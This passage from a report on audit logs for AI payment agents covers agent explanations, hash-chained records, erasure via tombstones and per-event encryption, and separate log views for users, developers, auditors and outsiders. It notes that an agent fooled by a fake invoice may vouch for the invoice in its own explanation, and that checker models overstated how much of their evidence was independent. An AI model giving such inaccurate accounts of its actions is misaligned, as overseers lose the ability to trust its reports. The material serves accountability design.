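After a mistaken payment, Maria would ask the agent why it paid. Its answer is another output of the same model, often based on the same information. If a fake invoice misled the agent, its explanation may well describe the invoice as genuine. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and the confidence statement used to justify the action.

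Having a second AI check the first doesn't necessarily help, because it can miss the same errors if it uses the same model, documents and objective. Only 4 of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described a checker independent of the agent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their recorder. They say that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Sharif's format allows a hash of the reasoning, which could prove that a particular text existed at the time, but not that it caused the action.

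Readers tend to give such accounts too much credit. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to investigate agents' logs and label which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overstated the share of such evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A panel of human readers, asked whether logs had been altered, noticed only 37% of the altered ones.

An explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. The same AI models correctly identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the agent's log, but in at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. If Maria's agent replies that the invoice gave a new account number, she should get the invoice, the approval and the bank's record and check whether they match.

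### Deleting private data without breaking the chain

A chain that breaks whenever someone deletes a record conflicts with the right to erasure. One solution is to keep private content out of the chain and include only its hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate computer and encrypts the sensitive fields of each record. When the retention period ends, the system clears those fields but keeps the hash, the decision and its outcome. The chain remains valid, and the system adds an entry recording the deletion.

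Sharif's method is weaker. It replaces the deleted record with a tombstone, a marker that gives the reason and date of deletion. The replacement changes the record's hash, so the next link no longer matches. The tombstone includes the original hash so that the checking software accepts the break. But a provider could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing record and cite a privacy request. This would be riskier for the provider if each deletion required a signed entry in the chain naming the person who authorised it.

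Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. Agent Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each event, so the provider can disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. But it derives the keys for each batch of 100 events from a single batch key, and a court that obtained the batch key could open all 100. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event either, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies data protection law.

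The remaining hash can reveal the deleted content if it was easy to guess. A developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the content. The log would still contain the time and the name of the tool, so someone with the roofer's bank records might identify Maria.

### A different view for each reader

Encrypting fields separately would also help a provider create the separate views that Shi and DiFranzo propose. For the payment, the views for four kinds of reader could look like this:

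| Reader | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Maria, the user | The payment, its current status, and whether she can still cancel it |
| The agent's developer | The detailed steps and any errors |
| An auditor | The policy and software versions, the limits on the agent's credentials, the approval, and any override |
| The roofer, as an outsider | The payment that involves him, the authority for it, the responsible company, and how to get a correction |

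Shi and DiFranzo don't list a separate view for fiduciaries. Maria's son would need one too, and the system should record what he opens, because he could misuse the information.

The views would share an action identifier, but the provider could still show the roofer and the auditor different amounts. A Merkle tree could prevent this if the provider hashed each field separately, with its own random value, and gave the root to someone else to keep. The roofer could then check the amount against that root without seeing Maria's balance. Shi and DiFranzo don't propose this mechanism, and they haven't tested the views with users or auditors.

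They do suggest setting retention periods by type of action and preserving selected evidence once a dispute begins.
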